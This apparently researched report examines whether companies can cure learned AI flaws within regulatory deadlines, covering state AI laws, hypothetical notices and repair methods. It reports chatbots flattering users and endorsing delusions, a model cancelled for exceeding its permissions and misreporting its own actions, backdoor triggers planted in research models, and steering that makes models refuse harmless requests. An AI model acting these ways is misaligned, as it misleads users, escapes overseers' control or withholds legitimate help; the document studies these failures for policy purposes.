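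One product can have several kinds of flaw at once, and they can be connected. Until September 2017, Earnest's model for refinancing student loans used the average default rate at an applicant's college. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than White ones. Someone at Earnest had chosen that factor, so the company could remove it, and did. But the attorney general also alleged that Earnest later designed another model, at least partly, to replicate its earlier lending decisions. If so, the second model could have learned the same bias without anyone adding the default rate back.

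Earnest's rejection letters show that even a paperwork violation can depend on the model. Staff picked the reasons for a rejection from a drop-down menu that left out some of the factors the models used, so some applicants received the wrong reason. Earnest could fix that by adding the missing factors to the menu. That would not help in other cases, where its software failed to produce a specific reason and an employee had to work out why the model had rejected someone without being able to see how the model had produced that result.

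### When a flaw breaks no rule

Several of TRAIGA's bans depend on what the company intended. The Texas Legislature prohibited developing or deploying an AI system:

- in a manner that "intentionally aims" to encourage self-harm, violence or crime;
- with the "sole intent" of restricting constitutional rights;
- with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class, such as people of one race or sex;
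- with the "sole intent" of producing child sexual abuse images or unlawful sexual deepfakes (for this ban, the law says "distributing" instead of "deploying").

ChatGPT's flattery would probably not have violated the first of these, even if it had encouraged someone to starve. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* described such behaviour as an unintended side effect of trying to make the model useful and supportive. The words "sole intent" narrow the ban on deepfake systems even further. It would probably not cover a general-purpose image generator, which has many legitimate uses, however often the generator produced deepfakes.

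An earlier and broader Texas bill, the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, defined algorithmic discrimination to include an unlawful "impact" on a group, which a company can cause unintentionally. In March 2025 the sponsor replaced that draft with a bill that requires intent, which the law firm Fisher Phillips called a move to a "soft-touch" approach. Under the final text, a disparate impact (a worse outcome for one group) is not enough by itself to prove discrimination. Yet the sponsor's statement in the Legislature's analysis of the new bill cited concerns that AI systems might "inadvertently" perpetuate bias.

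There is a reasonable case for requiring intent, since developers can't foresee everything a model will do and other laws already cover some unintended harm. But the requirement makes the cure period odd, because the companies that most need one under these bans are those that set out to do something forbidden, while a company with an accidental flaw may have no violation to cure. A company might argue that it had cured a violation by abandoning its forbidden aim, although the model still behaved as it had learned to. A court might reject this argument because the company would now be deploying the system with full knowledge of its effects, though knowing that a product sometimes causes harm is different from intending that harm.

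TRAIGA's duty to tell people about the use of AI is an exception. It covers health-care providers as well as state agencies, and it applies whether or not anyone meant to hide that use.

Laws against unfair or deceptive business practices can cover accidental flaws. The Massachusetts Attorney General alleged that Earnest "knew or should have known" that its practices were unfair, which is much easier to prove than an intent to disadvantage Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest denied the allegations and paid $2.5 million to settle, so no court ruled on them. In Texas, a difference in outcomes between groups of applicants would not have been enough to prove a violation of TRAIGA.

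In December 2025, 42 attorneys general applied similar reasoning to chatbots. They wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, to demand safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). The law firm Fox Rothschild (2025) reported that the letter relied on existing duties to warn users of risks and not to market defective products. The attorneys general also argued that flattering and delusional answers could be "dark patterns", or designs that manipulate users.

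The letter, which the Iowa Attorney General has published, shows how hard it is to describe a learned tendency. The attorneys general list incidents they link to chatbots, including poisonings, hospitalisations for psychosis and "delusional spirals". These are good reasons to investigate, but an engineer at one of the companies could not tell from the list which conversations to test or how rare harmful answers would have to become.

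### When there is a violation without a flaw

A company can violate Colorado's new AI act even if its model works perfectly. The earlier act, from 2024, would have required companies to take care to prevent discrimination by high-risk AI systems and to assess those systems' risks. Legislators replaced those duties with notice requirements and limited consumer rights, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) explains. A lender that forgets to tell applicants about its software can cure the violation by telling them, whether or not the software is biased.

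The requirement for human review may be an exception. The Colorado General Assembly's definition requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand the main factors behind the system's output. If nobody can identify those factors, as sometimes happened at Earnest, appointing and training a reviewer will not be enough. But the act requires review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

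So the two state AI laws with cure periods apply mainly to paperwork and, in Texas, to deliberate misconduct. This weakens the complaint that they excuse companies for dangerous flaws, because many such flaws never violate these laws. It also means neither law gives much guidance on how to write a notice about a learned tendency, and a Texas notice need only name the provisions at issue.

The next three cases assume that a state has gone further and made harmful model behaviour a violation, whatever the company intended, but gives the company 60 days to cure it. The notices and their figures are invented.

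### A hiring model that ranks women lower

An employer uses a model to rank job applicants and interviews those near the top. A regulator writes:

> From January to June, your system recommended 12% of female applicants and 20% of male applicants for interview. We allege that this is unlawful sex discrimination. You have 60 days to cure the violation.

This complaint is more precise than most complaints about AI because it gives a period, an outcome and two rates, but the employer still can't tell what result would count as a cure. The regulator might want equal interview rates or equal treatment of equally qualified people, and these can conflict. Suppose the job requires a licence that 20% of the men and 15% of the women hold. A model that recommended exactly the licensed applicants would still recommend a higher share of the men, while one that equalised the rates would have to recommend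 some unlicensed women or pass over some licensed men. The regulator would also have to decide whether the licence was necessary for the job.

The notice also doesn't identify the cause. The employer might remove applicants' sex from the data, but a hiring model could still infer it from a hobby or a gap in employment. Earnest's model had allegedly disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants in a similar way, through the default rates at their colleges.

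Existing AI laws would be of limited use here. Greenberg Traurig's *TRAIGA* (2025) argues that the Texas act doesn't apply to employment, because its definition of a consumer excludes people acting in an employment context. That reading is debatable, since the act's ban on discrimination protects members of a "protected class" and doesn't mention consumers. Even if the act applied, the regulator would have to prove intent. In Colorado, the attorney general could require the employer to tell rejected applicants about the system, but the employer could comply without changing any rankings.

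### A chatbot that fails only in long conversations

A chatbot gives sensible answers at first, but after hours of conversation it starts to agree with a user's delusions. This is a plausible way for flattery to develop. OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of a user can sometimes make flattery worse. The regulator writes:

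> In three conversations of more than 200 messages, your chatbot told users that their delusions were true. It advised one of them to stop taking prescribed medication. We allege that this is an unfair practice. You have 60 days to cure the violation.

The company would have to guess what causes the flaw. It might be the length of the conversation, the subject, the user's state of mind or something the chatbot remembered from an earlier conversation. If the company tested single questions, it might find nothing wrong, and it might be unable to reproduce the three conversations without the users' stored memories.

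The regulator has not specified how to count failures either. Suppose one reply in 10,000 endorses a delusion. If failures were independent, a conversation with 200 replies would have about a 2% chance of containing at least one. The company could report a failure rate of 0.01% per reply while the regulator reported 2% per conversation. But the failures would not be independent, because the model builds on what it has already written. An average over all replies would hide a much higher rate near the end of a conversation.

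It is also unclear whether the company could comply by ending every conversation after 100 messages. That would prevent the conversations described in the notice, but a user could continue in a new one.

### A deployer that cannot change the model

A pharmacy runs a chatbot for customers, using a model that it rents from a large AI company. The pharmacy is a deployer, meaning that it puts an AI system into use, and it has no access to the weights. The regulator writes:

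> On March 3, your chatbot advised a customer to replace table salt with sodium bromide. We allege that this is an unfair practice. You have 60 days to cure the violation.

The pharmacy can't retrain the model, but it can rewrite the chatbot's instructions, add a filter, switch suppliers or shut the chatbot down. Whether any of these counts as a cure depends on where the violation is, and the regulator hasn't said whether it is in the pharmacy's product or in the underlying model. If it is in the product, the pharmacy may be able to cure it even while the supplier's other customers go on giving people the same advice. If it is in the model, the regulator should have sent the notice to the model's supplier instead of the pharmacy.

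NOVA AI, one of the companies in the Italian investigation, was in a similar position. It gives users access to several chatbots in one place and is built on other companies' technology, according to BDK Advokati's *AI hallucinations as a consumer protection issue* (2025). It agreed to tell consumers that it neither combines nor processes the chatbots' answers. It could promise this because the case was about disclosure, but it could not have promised that the other companies' models would stop inventing facts.

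The supplier would need more information than the notice contains. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 systems for reporting problems with AI and consulted 49 experts. Developers told them that fixing a flaw requires knowing the model, its version, how the user reached it and where the user was, since local laws differ. Most of the systems collect only the model's name, which the pharmacy's customer probably wouldn't know, or leave the other details to an open-ended question.

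Colorado's act divides responsibility between developers and deployers. A deployer has to pass on certain details about a system only if the developer has supplied them. In a discrimination lawsuit, the court divides fault between the two companies, and the developer is not liable if the deployer used the system in a way the developer had not intended or documented. A company generally can't use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other. These rules wouldn't settle the pharmacy's case, which isn't about discrimination, and the Texas Legislature included no comparable rules for dividing fault in TRAIGA.

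Even if the pharmacy finds instructions that stop the advice, they may no longer work if the supplier updates the model a month later. TRAIGA has no equivalent of Colorado's rule about announcing important updates, so a Texas pharmacy might not learn that the model had changed until another customer complained.

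## The available repairs and what each one changes

The second condition for a cure period is that the business can correct the violation in the time allowed. A company whose chatbot recommends bromide has at least eight ways to respond, some of which it could carry out in an evening. Most of the quick ones don't change the model's weights, so the model still tends to give the advice, but users are kept from seeing it. The slower ones change the weights, though that doesn't guarantee that the tendency is gone.

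Someone asking about salt today is equally safe whichever method the company used, as long as they never see the dangerous advice. The method matters more later, because a company can drop an instruction or a filter in its next update, and other products built on the same model may never have had it.

### Withdrawing a function or a whole model

The simplest response is containment, which stops the harm by restricting or switching off a function. OpenAI could make ChatGPT decline every question about diet, much as xAI restricted image editing in Grok. Containment leaves the model's weights unchanged, and the company can undo it.

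Containment is reliable because nobody has to understand the flaw first. But users lose the good answers along with the bad ones, and that loss can be serious. In the medical test by Wu and colleagues, giving no advice had more potential for severe harm than the worst model's advice.

A company can also withdraw a whole model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025, when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. It then brought GPT-4o back because some paying users wanted more time to switch and preferred its warmth (OpenAI, 2026). By the time OpenAI announced a second withdrawal, for February 13, 2026, only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. These were business decisions rather than responses to a violation, but they show that a company can easily reverse a withdrawal and can limit it to one product. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*,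 outside developers could go on using GPT-4o in their own products, so a pharmacy whose chatbot ran on it would not have had to change anything.

Containment works best before release. OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the launch in late September. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reported that people had expected the model to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two tests, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other how it reported its own actions.

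No user had to suffer from those flaws first, and OpenAI had no deadline for dealing with them. A company that finds a flaw after a regulator's notice has 60 days to deal with it, while people are already using the product. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credited OpenAI for the decision but argued that a private company should not be the one to make it.

### Rolling back to an earlier version

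In a rollback, the company replaces the current weights with those of an earlier version. OpenAI did this in April 2025 after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. OpenAI gave the dates:

- Thursday, April 24: the company began releasing the update, and it finished the next day.
- Saturday and Sunday, April 26 and 27: staff monitored early use and users' feedback. By Sunday it was clear to them that the model was not behaving as they wanted.
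- Late on Sunday night: they changed ChatGPT's instructions to reduce the flattery quickly.
- Monday, April 28: they began the rollback. It took about 24 hours, partly because they wanted to avoid causing new problems.

The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI acted without a notice from any regulator. It is a strong example for people who think cure periods suit software.

OpenAI had the advantage of knowing that the update had caused the problem, and it still had the better version that people had been using until a few days earlier. OpenAI believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check during training. The rollback reversed all of them, so the company didn't need to know which one was to blame. If every earlier version of ChatGPT had also recommended bromide, OpenAI would have had no better version to roll back to.

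OpenAI's explanation of why it missed the problem suggests that other companies could make the same mistake. Staff had been discussing the risk of flattery for some time, but the experts who tried the update were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had tests for invented facts and deception, but it used them mostly to track progress, and a bad result would not necessarily have stopped a launch.

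Afterwards OpenAI promised to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when other measurements looked good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, let some users volunteer to try new versions early, and announce even subtle updates. An outsider can't easily check whether it kept all these promises, but cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra was consistent with the first one.

To undo a rollback, the company only has to release the newer weights again. A rollback also restores all the old version's flaws. OpenAI later found in tests that GPT-4o still flattered people after the rollback, and kept working on the problem.

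### Changing the instructions

Most chatbots receive a set of instructions, called a system prompt, before the user's first message. The model processes the instructions as part of the text so far, and they change the probabilities it gives to the next token. A sentence such as "never suggest bromide as a food" would make an answer about salt substitutes much less likely to mention bromide. The company can add the sentence for every user at once and undo the change by deleting it.

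Adding instructions doesn't change the model's weights, so the repair works only where the instructions are present. This may be why Cantor and colleagues got such different answers from the same models in apps and through direct access, although the apps may also have had filters.

Instructions are also a fairly weak repair. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), they are easy to modify but affect a model's answers less than further training does. A model can also fail to follow them. OpenAI trains its models to put the company's instructions ahead of developers', and developers' ahead of users'. But it reported that GPT-5's standard model had got worse on its tests of this ordering, so an instruction that worked before an update may work less well afterwards.

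### Adding a filter

A filter is a separate check on what goes into a chatbot or comes out of it. It can be a list of forbidden words, or a second, usually smaller model trained on examples to recognise dangerous answers. When the filter flags an answer, the software can replace it with a refusal or make the chatbot try again. The chatbot's weights don't change, so removing the filter restores the old behaviour completely.

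A company can update a filter without changing the chatbot. If a regulator sends the company a saved conversation about sodium bromide, engineers could add that conversation and a few hundred rewordings to the filter's training examples. A filter trained on examples can also catch wordings that nobody included, which a word list can't do.

A filter can withhold a wrong answer but can't supply the right one, and this limitation has become the central issue in two complaints about ChatGPT under European law.

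### Blocking a false statement or correcting it

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can have inaccurate personal data about them corrected "without undue delay", according to *The right to rectification* by Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission. A company has one month to tell the person what it has done, and can take two more if the requests are complex or numerous, according to the Commission's *How long will it take?* If it decides to do nothing, it must give its reasons within the first month.

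This deadline is a little like a cure period, but it starts when the affected person makes a request rather than when an official sends a notice, and nobody promises to waive a penalty if the company meets it.

In April 2024, noyb, a privacy organisation based in Vienna, filed the first complaint. ChatGPT had repeatedly given the wrong date of birth for a public figure, who asked OpenAI to correct or erase it. OpenAI refused because it could not correct the data, according to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it*. OpenAI said it could block data for certain prompts, such as those containing the person's name. Blocking would keep the wrong date from appearing but would not make ChatGPT any more able to give the right one.

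The second complaint concerned Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man who asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this was true, but the answer correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons. According to noyb (2025), Holmen complained to OpenAI and received a standard reply. In March 2025, noyb took the case to Norway's data protection authority.

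ChatGPT had already stopped generating the story by then. OpenAI had released a new model that could search the web when someone asked about a person, which most people would probably call a fix. The company said in a statement, quoted in BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, that the complaint concerned an older version and that online search had improved accuracy.

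noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) takes a stricter view. It argues that false information may still be inside the model, that the GDPR covers data a company holds internally as much as data it shows to people, and that Holmen can't be sure the story has gone unless OpenAI retrains the entire model. The complaint asks for less than that. It wants the regulator to order OpenAI to delete the false output and to fine-tune the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also suggests a fine.

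The model may never have stored anything for OpenAI to delete. Jansen writes in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that the model generates invented facts as new content rather than copying them from errors in the training data. If so, ChatGPT may have put the story together from a few true details and the usual form of crime reports. The flaw would then be a tendency to make things up about people it knows little about. Web search helps by giving the model something true to read, but the tendency may remain whenever it answers without searching. Even retraining might not remove it, since a new model could invent a different story.

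The wrong birthday is a simpler case because there is one correct answer. Blocking questions about it only suppresses the error. To correct it, the company would have to make the chatbot reliably give the right date, either by changing the weights or by having it look the date up. Looking it up would satisfy a user who wants the right date, but perhaps not a regulator who agrees with noyb about what the company holds internally.

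As far as the public record shows, no regulator has decided either case. According to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, Austria's authority tried to broker a settlement in the first case in May 2024 and later decided that the case was not Austria's alone to handle, and a complaint-handling unit at the Irish regulator had it by January 2025. noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as pending in October 2026, two years and five months after noyb filed it. The Norwegian complaint also went to Ireland, and noyb recorded that the Irish regulator was leading it by June 2025. Companies have a month to reply to a request for correction, but after more than two years no regulator has ruled on whether blocking is enough.

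Texas's AI law doesn't settle whether a filter counts as a cure either. An attorney general concerned with what a chatbot tells people might reasonably accept one, since the law is about AI systems and a filter is part of the system. A privacy regulator has a stronger reason to care about what is in the weights.

### Steering the model while it runs

When a model reads text, it uses its weights to calculate many intermediate numbers, called activations, before it calculates probabilities for the next token. The weights are the same for every text, but the activations differ. In activation steering, researchers can look for a pattern of activations that goes with refusing a request, then add that pattern while the model is running to make it more likely to refuse.

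Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) describe several versions of steering in *PatchBench*. The simplest adds the pattern for every request, while a more selective one adds it only when the model's activations suggest the request is harmful. They also found that steering could make models refuse harmless questions. If a company stops adding the pattern, the model behaves exactly as it did before.

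Steering changes the model's activations as it forms an answer, before a filter would check the finished text. But it doesn't change the weights, so the flaw remains in them. The pharmacy couldn't use steering because someone who only rents a model normally can't access its activations.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is further training that changes an existing model's weights. Developers either show the model examples of better answers or rate the answers it gives. The model keeps most of what it learned before. The unwanted tendency usually becomes weaker, but no one can identify where in the weights it was. Developers can undo the change if they have kept a copy of the old weights.

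OpenAI used this kind of training against flattery in GPT-5. It had the model respond to conversations like those in ChatGPT, scored each response for flattery, and used the scores as a training signal. On a fixed set of test conversations, where lower scores are better, the latest version of GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's standard model 0.052, and its reasoning model 0.040. In early trials with real users, flattery was 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

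These are large improvements, but OpenAI measured them itself, and some of the difference may come from GPT-5 being a different model. GPT-5 came out 101 days after the rollback began, longer than even the 90 days Iowa allows for a cure. OpenAI was building a new model, though, so the flattery alone may not have taken that long to fix.

A smaller update was quicker. OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It said the update it launched on October 3, 2025 gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of its standards than the August 15 version. The two versions were 49 days apart, so a company might manage something similar within the 60 days Texas allows, although OpenAI may have started work before August. Between 20% and 35% of the bad responses would remain. Whether that is a cure depends on the failure rate the law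 will tolerate, which Texas's law doesn't specify.

### Repairing a model from one complaint

A regulator often has only one example of a flaw, and fine-tuning on that example alone may teach the model little about similar cases. In *Patcher*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried to make a repair based on one example carry over to similar cases. They first planted a flaw in three small open models by training them on harmful answers. The models learned to comply with harmful requests when a secret trigger appeared, usually the phrase "Current year: 2026", and to refuse them otherwise. The researchers then gave their repair method one bad answer and the prompt that produced it.

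The method has three steps:

1. It measures how strongly each token in the prompt affected the probability of the bad answer. The tokens with the largest effect are probably the trigger.
2. It inserts those tokens into 150 other harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them, both with and without the trigger.
3. During this training, it penalises the model for changing its answers to 150 harmless requests, and for drifting too far from how it used to handle harmful requests without the trigger.

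Gao and colleagues tested 20 combinations of planted flaw and ordinary task on Llama-3.1-8B. The repair reduced the model's compliance with harmful requests that contained the trigger from between 91% and 99% to at most 5%. Ordinary fine-tuning left the model complying with 78% to 99% of them. The test requests came from a different collection than those used in the repair, so the model had not just memorised which requests to refuse. After the repair, its accuracy on the ordinary tasks fell by one to five percentage points.

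Gao and colleagues also prove that a low loss on the harmful requests guarantees a high average probability of refusing them. The loss is the number that training is meant to reduce, and it is small when the model is likely to give the intended refusal. If the average loss on these requests is at most ε, the average probability of refusal is at least e^−ε. For example, a loss of 0.05 guarantees an average of about 95%. But the guarantee covers only the mixture of requests used in the repair, and the attorney general will mostly care about requests that other people write.

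This is the best evidence here that a company can turn one complaint into a broad repair. But the researchers had made a particular phrase set off the bad behaviour, so the flaw had a single cause to find, which is unusual. ChatGPT's flattery probably had several causes, and searching one flattering conversation for a phrase that triggered it might well find nothing useful.

### Editing a fact or unlearning it

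Model editing aims to change one fact in the weights and leave the rest alone. ROME finds a part of the model that seems to hold the fact and alters it directly. MEND uses a second trained network to turn a desired correction into a change to the weights. A related approach, unlearning, aims to train the model until it no longer produces particular content. If either editing or unlearning worked, it would be a good solution to the birthday complaint, because OpenAI could replace or remove one date without rebuilding ChatGPT. As with fine-tuning, a company can reverse the change if it has kept the old weights.

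These methods did poorly in Gao and colleagues' comparison. In the same 20 tests, the model still complied with 91% to 97% of the triggered requests after ROME and 91% to 99% after MEND. An unlearning method called BAERASER reduced compliance to 19% in one test but left it at 75% or more in the other 19. After Mudjacking, which tries to repair a model from a reported failure, compliance ranged from 10% to 97% depending on the planted flaw and the task.

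Editing methods are too narrow for this kind of flaw, according to Gao and colleagues. Fine-tuning methods can fix the reported example while the trigger still works in other prompts. That would be a bad outcome under a cure rule, because the company could honestly show the attorney general that the chatbot no longer gave the answer in the complaint.

The comparison is a bit unfair to ROME and MEND, which are methods for updating individual facts. They might do much better at correcting a birthday than at removing a hidden trigger that affects every harmful request. Gao and colleagues were also comparing other people's methods with their own.

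A more basic limit is that the experiment measured what the models wrote, not what their weights contained. If a model still complies with 95% of the requests, the repair has clearly failed to remove the flaw, but if it complies with none, a prompt that nobody tried may still trigger the flaw. The planted flaws were already hidden in this way before any repair, since the models refused ordinary harmful requests and would have looked safe to a tester who didn't know the phrase. The same doubt applies to the successful repairs, including the one Gao and colleagues developed.

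To fix the bromide advice, the company needs to change what the chatbot recommends, and editing a single fact might not do that. Removing knowledge may not be the right goal, because the chatbot needs some information about sodium bromide to warn people against eating it.

### Retraining

The most thorough repair is to train a new model from scratch, with different data or different methods. Nothing in the old weights carries over, which is why noyb regards full retraining as the only way to be sure that false data about someone is gone. The company can go back to the old model if the new one is worse.

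Even so, the new model may learn the same flaw again. To prevent this, the company would have to find the cause in the training data, and Kane estimates that reading one dataset would take 85,000 years. Software can search for names and phrases much faster. It can easily find "sodium bromide", but finding all the passages that teach a model to be too agreeable would be much harder.

A new model can also bring new flaws. GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to improve on GPT-6 Astra, which had come out weeks earlier, but it did worse on the two tests that Jain described. A company that promises a regulator its next model will fix a problem may find at the end of the cure period that it shouldn't release that model.

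### What a company can do in 60 days

A company can nearly always do something useful within 60 days. In 2025 OpenAI changed ChatGPT's instructions overnight, restored the old weights the next day and spent the following months training a model that flattered people less. This order is sensible because the quick measures protect users during the training. But under TRAIGA a company could change only the instructions, send them to the attorney general and state that it had cured the violation.

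For most flaws, the second condition holds if a cure only has to reduce how much of the flaw users see. It holds much less often if the cure has to remove the flaw from the model, and the company may be unable to tell whether the removal worked. The table compares the eight repairs, roughly from fastest to slowest. Its last column applies to a business that rents its model, as the pharmacy does.

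| Repair | What the company changes | What stays in the weights | How to undo it | Can the pharmacy do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawing a function or model | Which features or models people can use | Everything, including the flaw | Switch it back on | Yes |
| Rolling back | Swaps in an earlier version's weights | Whatever flaws the earlier version had | Release the newer version again | Only if the supplier still offers the old version |
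| Changing instructions | The text the model reads before the user's message | Everything, including the flaw | Delete or rewrite the text | Yes |
| Adding a filter | A separate check on questions or answers | Everything, including the flaw | Remove the filter | Yes |
| Steering | The model's activations while it runs | Everything, including the flaw | Stop adding the pattern | No |
| Fine-tuning | Some or all of the weights | Most earlier learning, and often a weaker form of the flaw | Restore a saved copy of the weights | Only if the supplier offers it as a service |
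| Editing or unlearning | Weights linked to particular content | Most earlier learning, and possibly the content itself | Restore a saved copy of the weights | No |
| Retraining | All of the weights | Nothing from the old model, but the new one may learn the flaw again | Return to the old model | No |

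## How a repair can damage other behaviour or fail to last

The fourth condition for a cure period is that the correction lasts. A company that adds an appeal address to its privacy notice can expect the address to stay there, and adding it won't break the rest of the page. But repairing a learned model may cause a regression, meaning that something that worked before the change fails after it. There may also be a recurrence, meaning that the flaw comes back after the company has declared the repair complete.

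### Why one change affects other answers

A model uses largely the same weights to answer questions about salt, hot tubs and tax returns. When a company fine-tunes a chatbot to stop recommending bromide, each training step shifts many of those weights in whatever direction makes the better answer more likely, which can also change answers to other questions. Most of those answers may barely change, but the training does nothing to preserve them unless the company includes examples of them.

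Steering has a similar problem, although it doesn't change the weights. Questions about eating bromide and about putting it in a hot tub probably produce similar activations, so steering the model to refuse one may also push it to refuse the other.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. While training its models to offer an optional "Nerdy" personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave especially high ratings to metaphors about goblins and other creatures. It applied those ratings only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet the model's mentions of goblins rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's own answers as training examples then reinforced the habit.

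Training on something narrow can also have much worse effects. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code. The model then praised Nazis and gave dangerous medical advice, although neither appeared in the training examples. A company repairing a flaw would use better examples, but it would rely on the same training process.

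### PatchBench

Canesse and colleagues built PatchBench to measure how much a repair disturbs the behaviour around it. They took 27,870 prompts from 37 public collections, discarded duplicates and vague requests, and gave the remaining 15,314 to eight open models. They used automatic classifiers to help find answers that gave real help with something harmful, then checked the final selection by hand. They kept 50 failures for each model, 400 in total. Of these, 38.5% concerned weapons, 36% cyberattacks, and the rest crime, fraud and abuse.

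For each failure, a language model wrote 29 related prompts. Nineteen asked for the same harmful thing in different words, in French or Spanish, or with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. A repaired model should refuse these 19 and the original. It should still answer the other ten, which were harmless. Five copied the form of the original request and five reused its alarming words. If the original failure had been the bromide advice, a harmless prompt with the same form might ask what to use instead of sugar, and one with the same word might ask how much bromide to put in a hot tub.

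The researchers tested four kinds of steering:

- AST adds a refusal pattern every time.
- CAST adds it only when a request seems harmful.
- AdaSteer adjusts the strength of the pattern for each request, and adds a second pattern to counteract unnecessary refusals.
- AlphaSteer calculates a pattern from the request's own activations, using a formula meant to make the pattern vanish for harmless requests.

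In each cell of the table, the first number is the percentage of harmful requests the model refused, and the second is the percentage of harmless requests it answered. A perfect repair would score 100 on both.

| Model | No repair | AST | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
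| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 79.7 / 74.8 |

Every repair made the models refuse many more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. The damage varied widely. With AlphaSteer, Qwen refused 92.5% of the harmful requests and still answered 94.2% of the harmless ones. With AST, Gemma refused most of the harmful requests but answered only 28.4% of the harmless ones. No method was best on every model, so a company couldn't assume that a repair that worked on one model would work as well on another.

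The models also refused harmless requests for different reasons. AlphaSteer on Llama-3.1-8B mostly refused harmless prompts that had the same form as a harmful one, and did much better on those that only shared words with one. A company that checked only for overreaction to alarming words would have missed most of this damage.

A common way to check for side effects is to give the model a general exam before and after the repair. Canesse and colleagues used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many school and university subjects. With CAST, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell by 0.07 percentage points, while the share of harmless requests it answered fell by 26.3 points. For Gemma, the drops were 0.52 and 22 points. A company could truthfully tell the attorney general that its chatbot now refused the request in the complaint and scored almost the same on MMLU, even though the chatbot had also started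 refusing over a quarter of similar but harmless requests.

AlphaSteer showed the reverse pattern, lowering Mistral's score by 10.3 points on MMLU but only 3.4 points on the nearby harmless requests. So MMLU and the nearby requests each revealed damage that the other mostly missed.

These results probably overstate what ordinary users would notice, because the harmless prompts were deliberately close to harmful ones and most people never ask anything similar. But they may also understate the damage, because the test counted a harmless request as answered whenever the model did not refuse, even if the answer was wrong.

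The main results come from models with three to eight billion weights. Llama-4-Scout, which has 109 billion, showed a similar trade-off, but it is an open model, not one of the leading commercial ones. The experiment also tested only steering, so PatchBench gives no evidence on whether a filter or fine-tuning would do less damage.

### Right answers that turn wrong

Many repairs reach users as part of a new version of the model. OpenAI's answer to Holmen's complaint was a new version that could search the web, and its largest reductions in flattery came with GPT-5. A new version may fix the flaw that prompted a complaint and do better on average, but still get wrong some questions that the old one got right.

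To count these regressions, testers put the same questions to both versions and look only at the ones the old version answered correctly. The regression rate is the share of those that the new version gets wrong. The change in average accuracy depends on the answers that improved as well:

change in correct answers = wrong answers that became right − right answers that became wrong

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured regressions on individual test items after five updates to open models, using six tests of knowledge, maths and programming. Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but all 30 included regressions, at rates from 2.6% to 55.2%.

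The lowest rate of right answers becoming wrong was 31 in 1,196, for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 on a set of school maths problems. Accuracy on those problems rose by 3.1 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, the same update raised accuracy by 2.1 points, but 365 of 1,245 right answers became wrong. About 428 wrong answers must have become right to produce that gain.

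Suppose 100,000 people each ask a chatbot one question, and the old version answers 90,000 of them correctly. An update with the lowest of these regression rates, 2.6%, turns 2,340 of those right answers into wrong ones. If it also corrects 5,340 of the 10,000 wrong answers, the company can announce that accuracy has risen from 90% to 93%, despite the 2,340 new errors. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the flattery update. At the same rates, one question from each of them would produce 11.7 million new errors.

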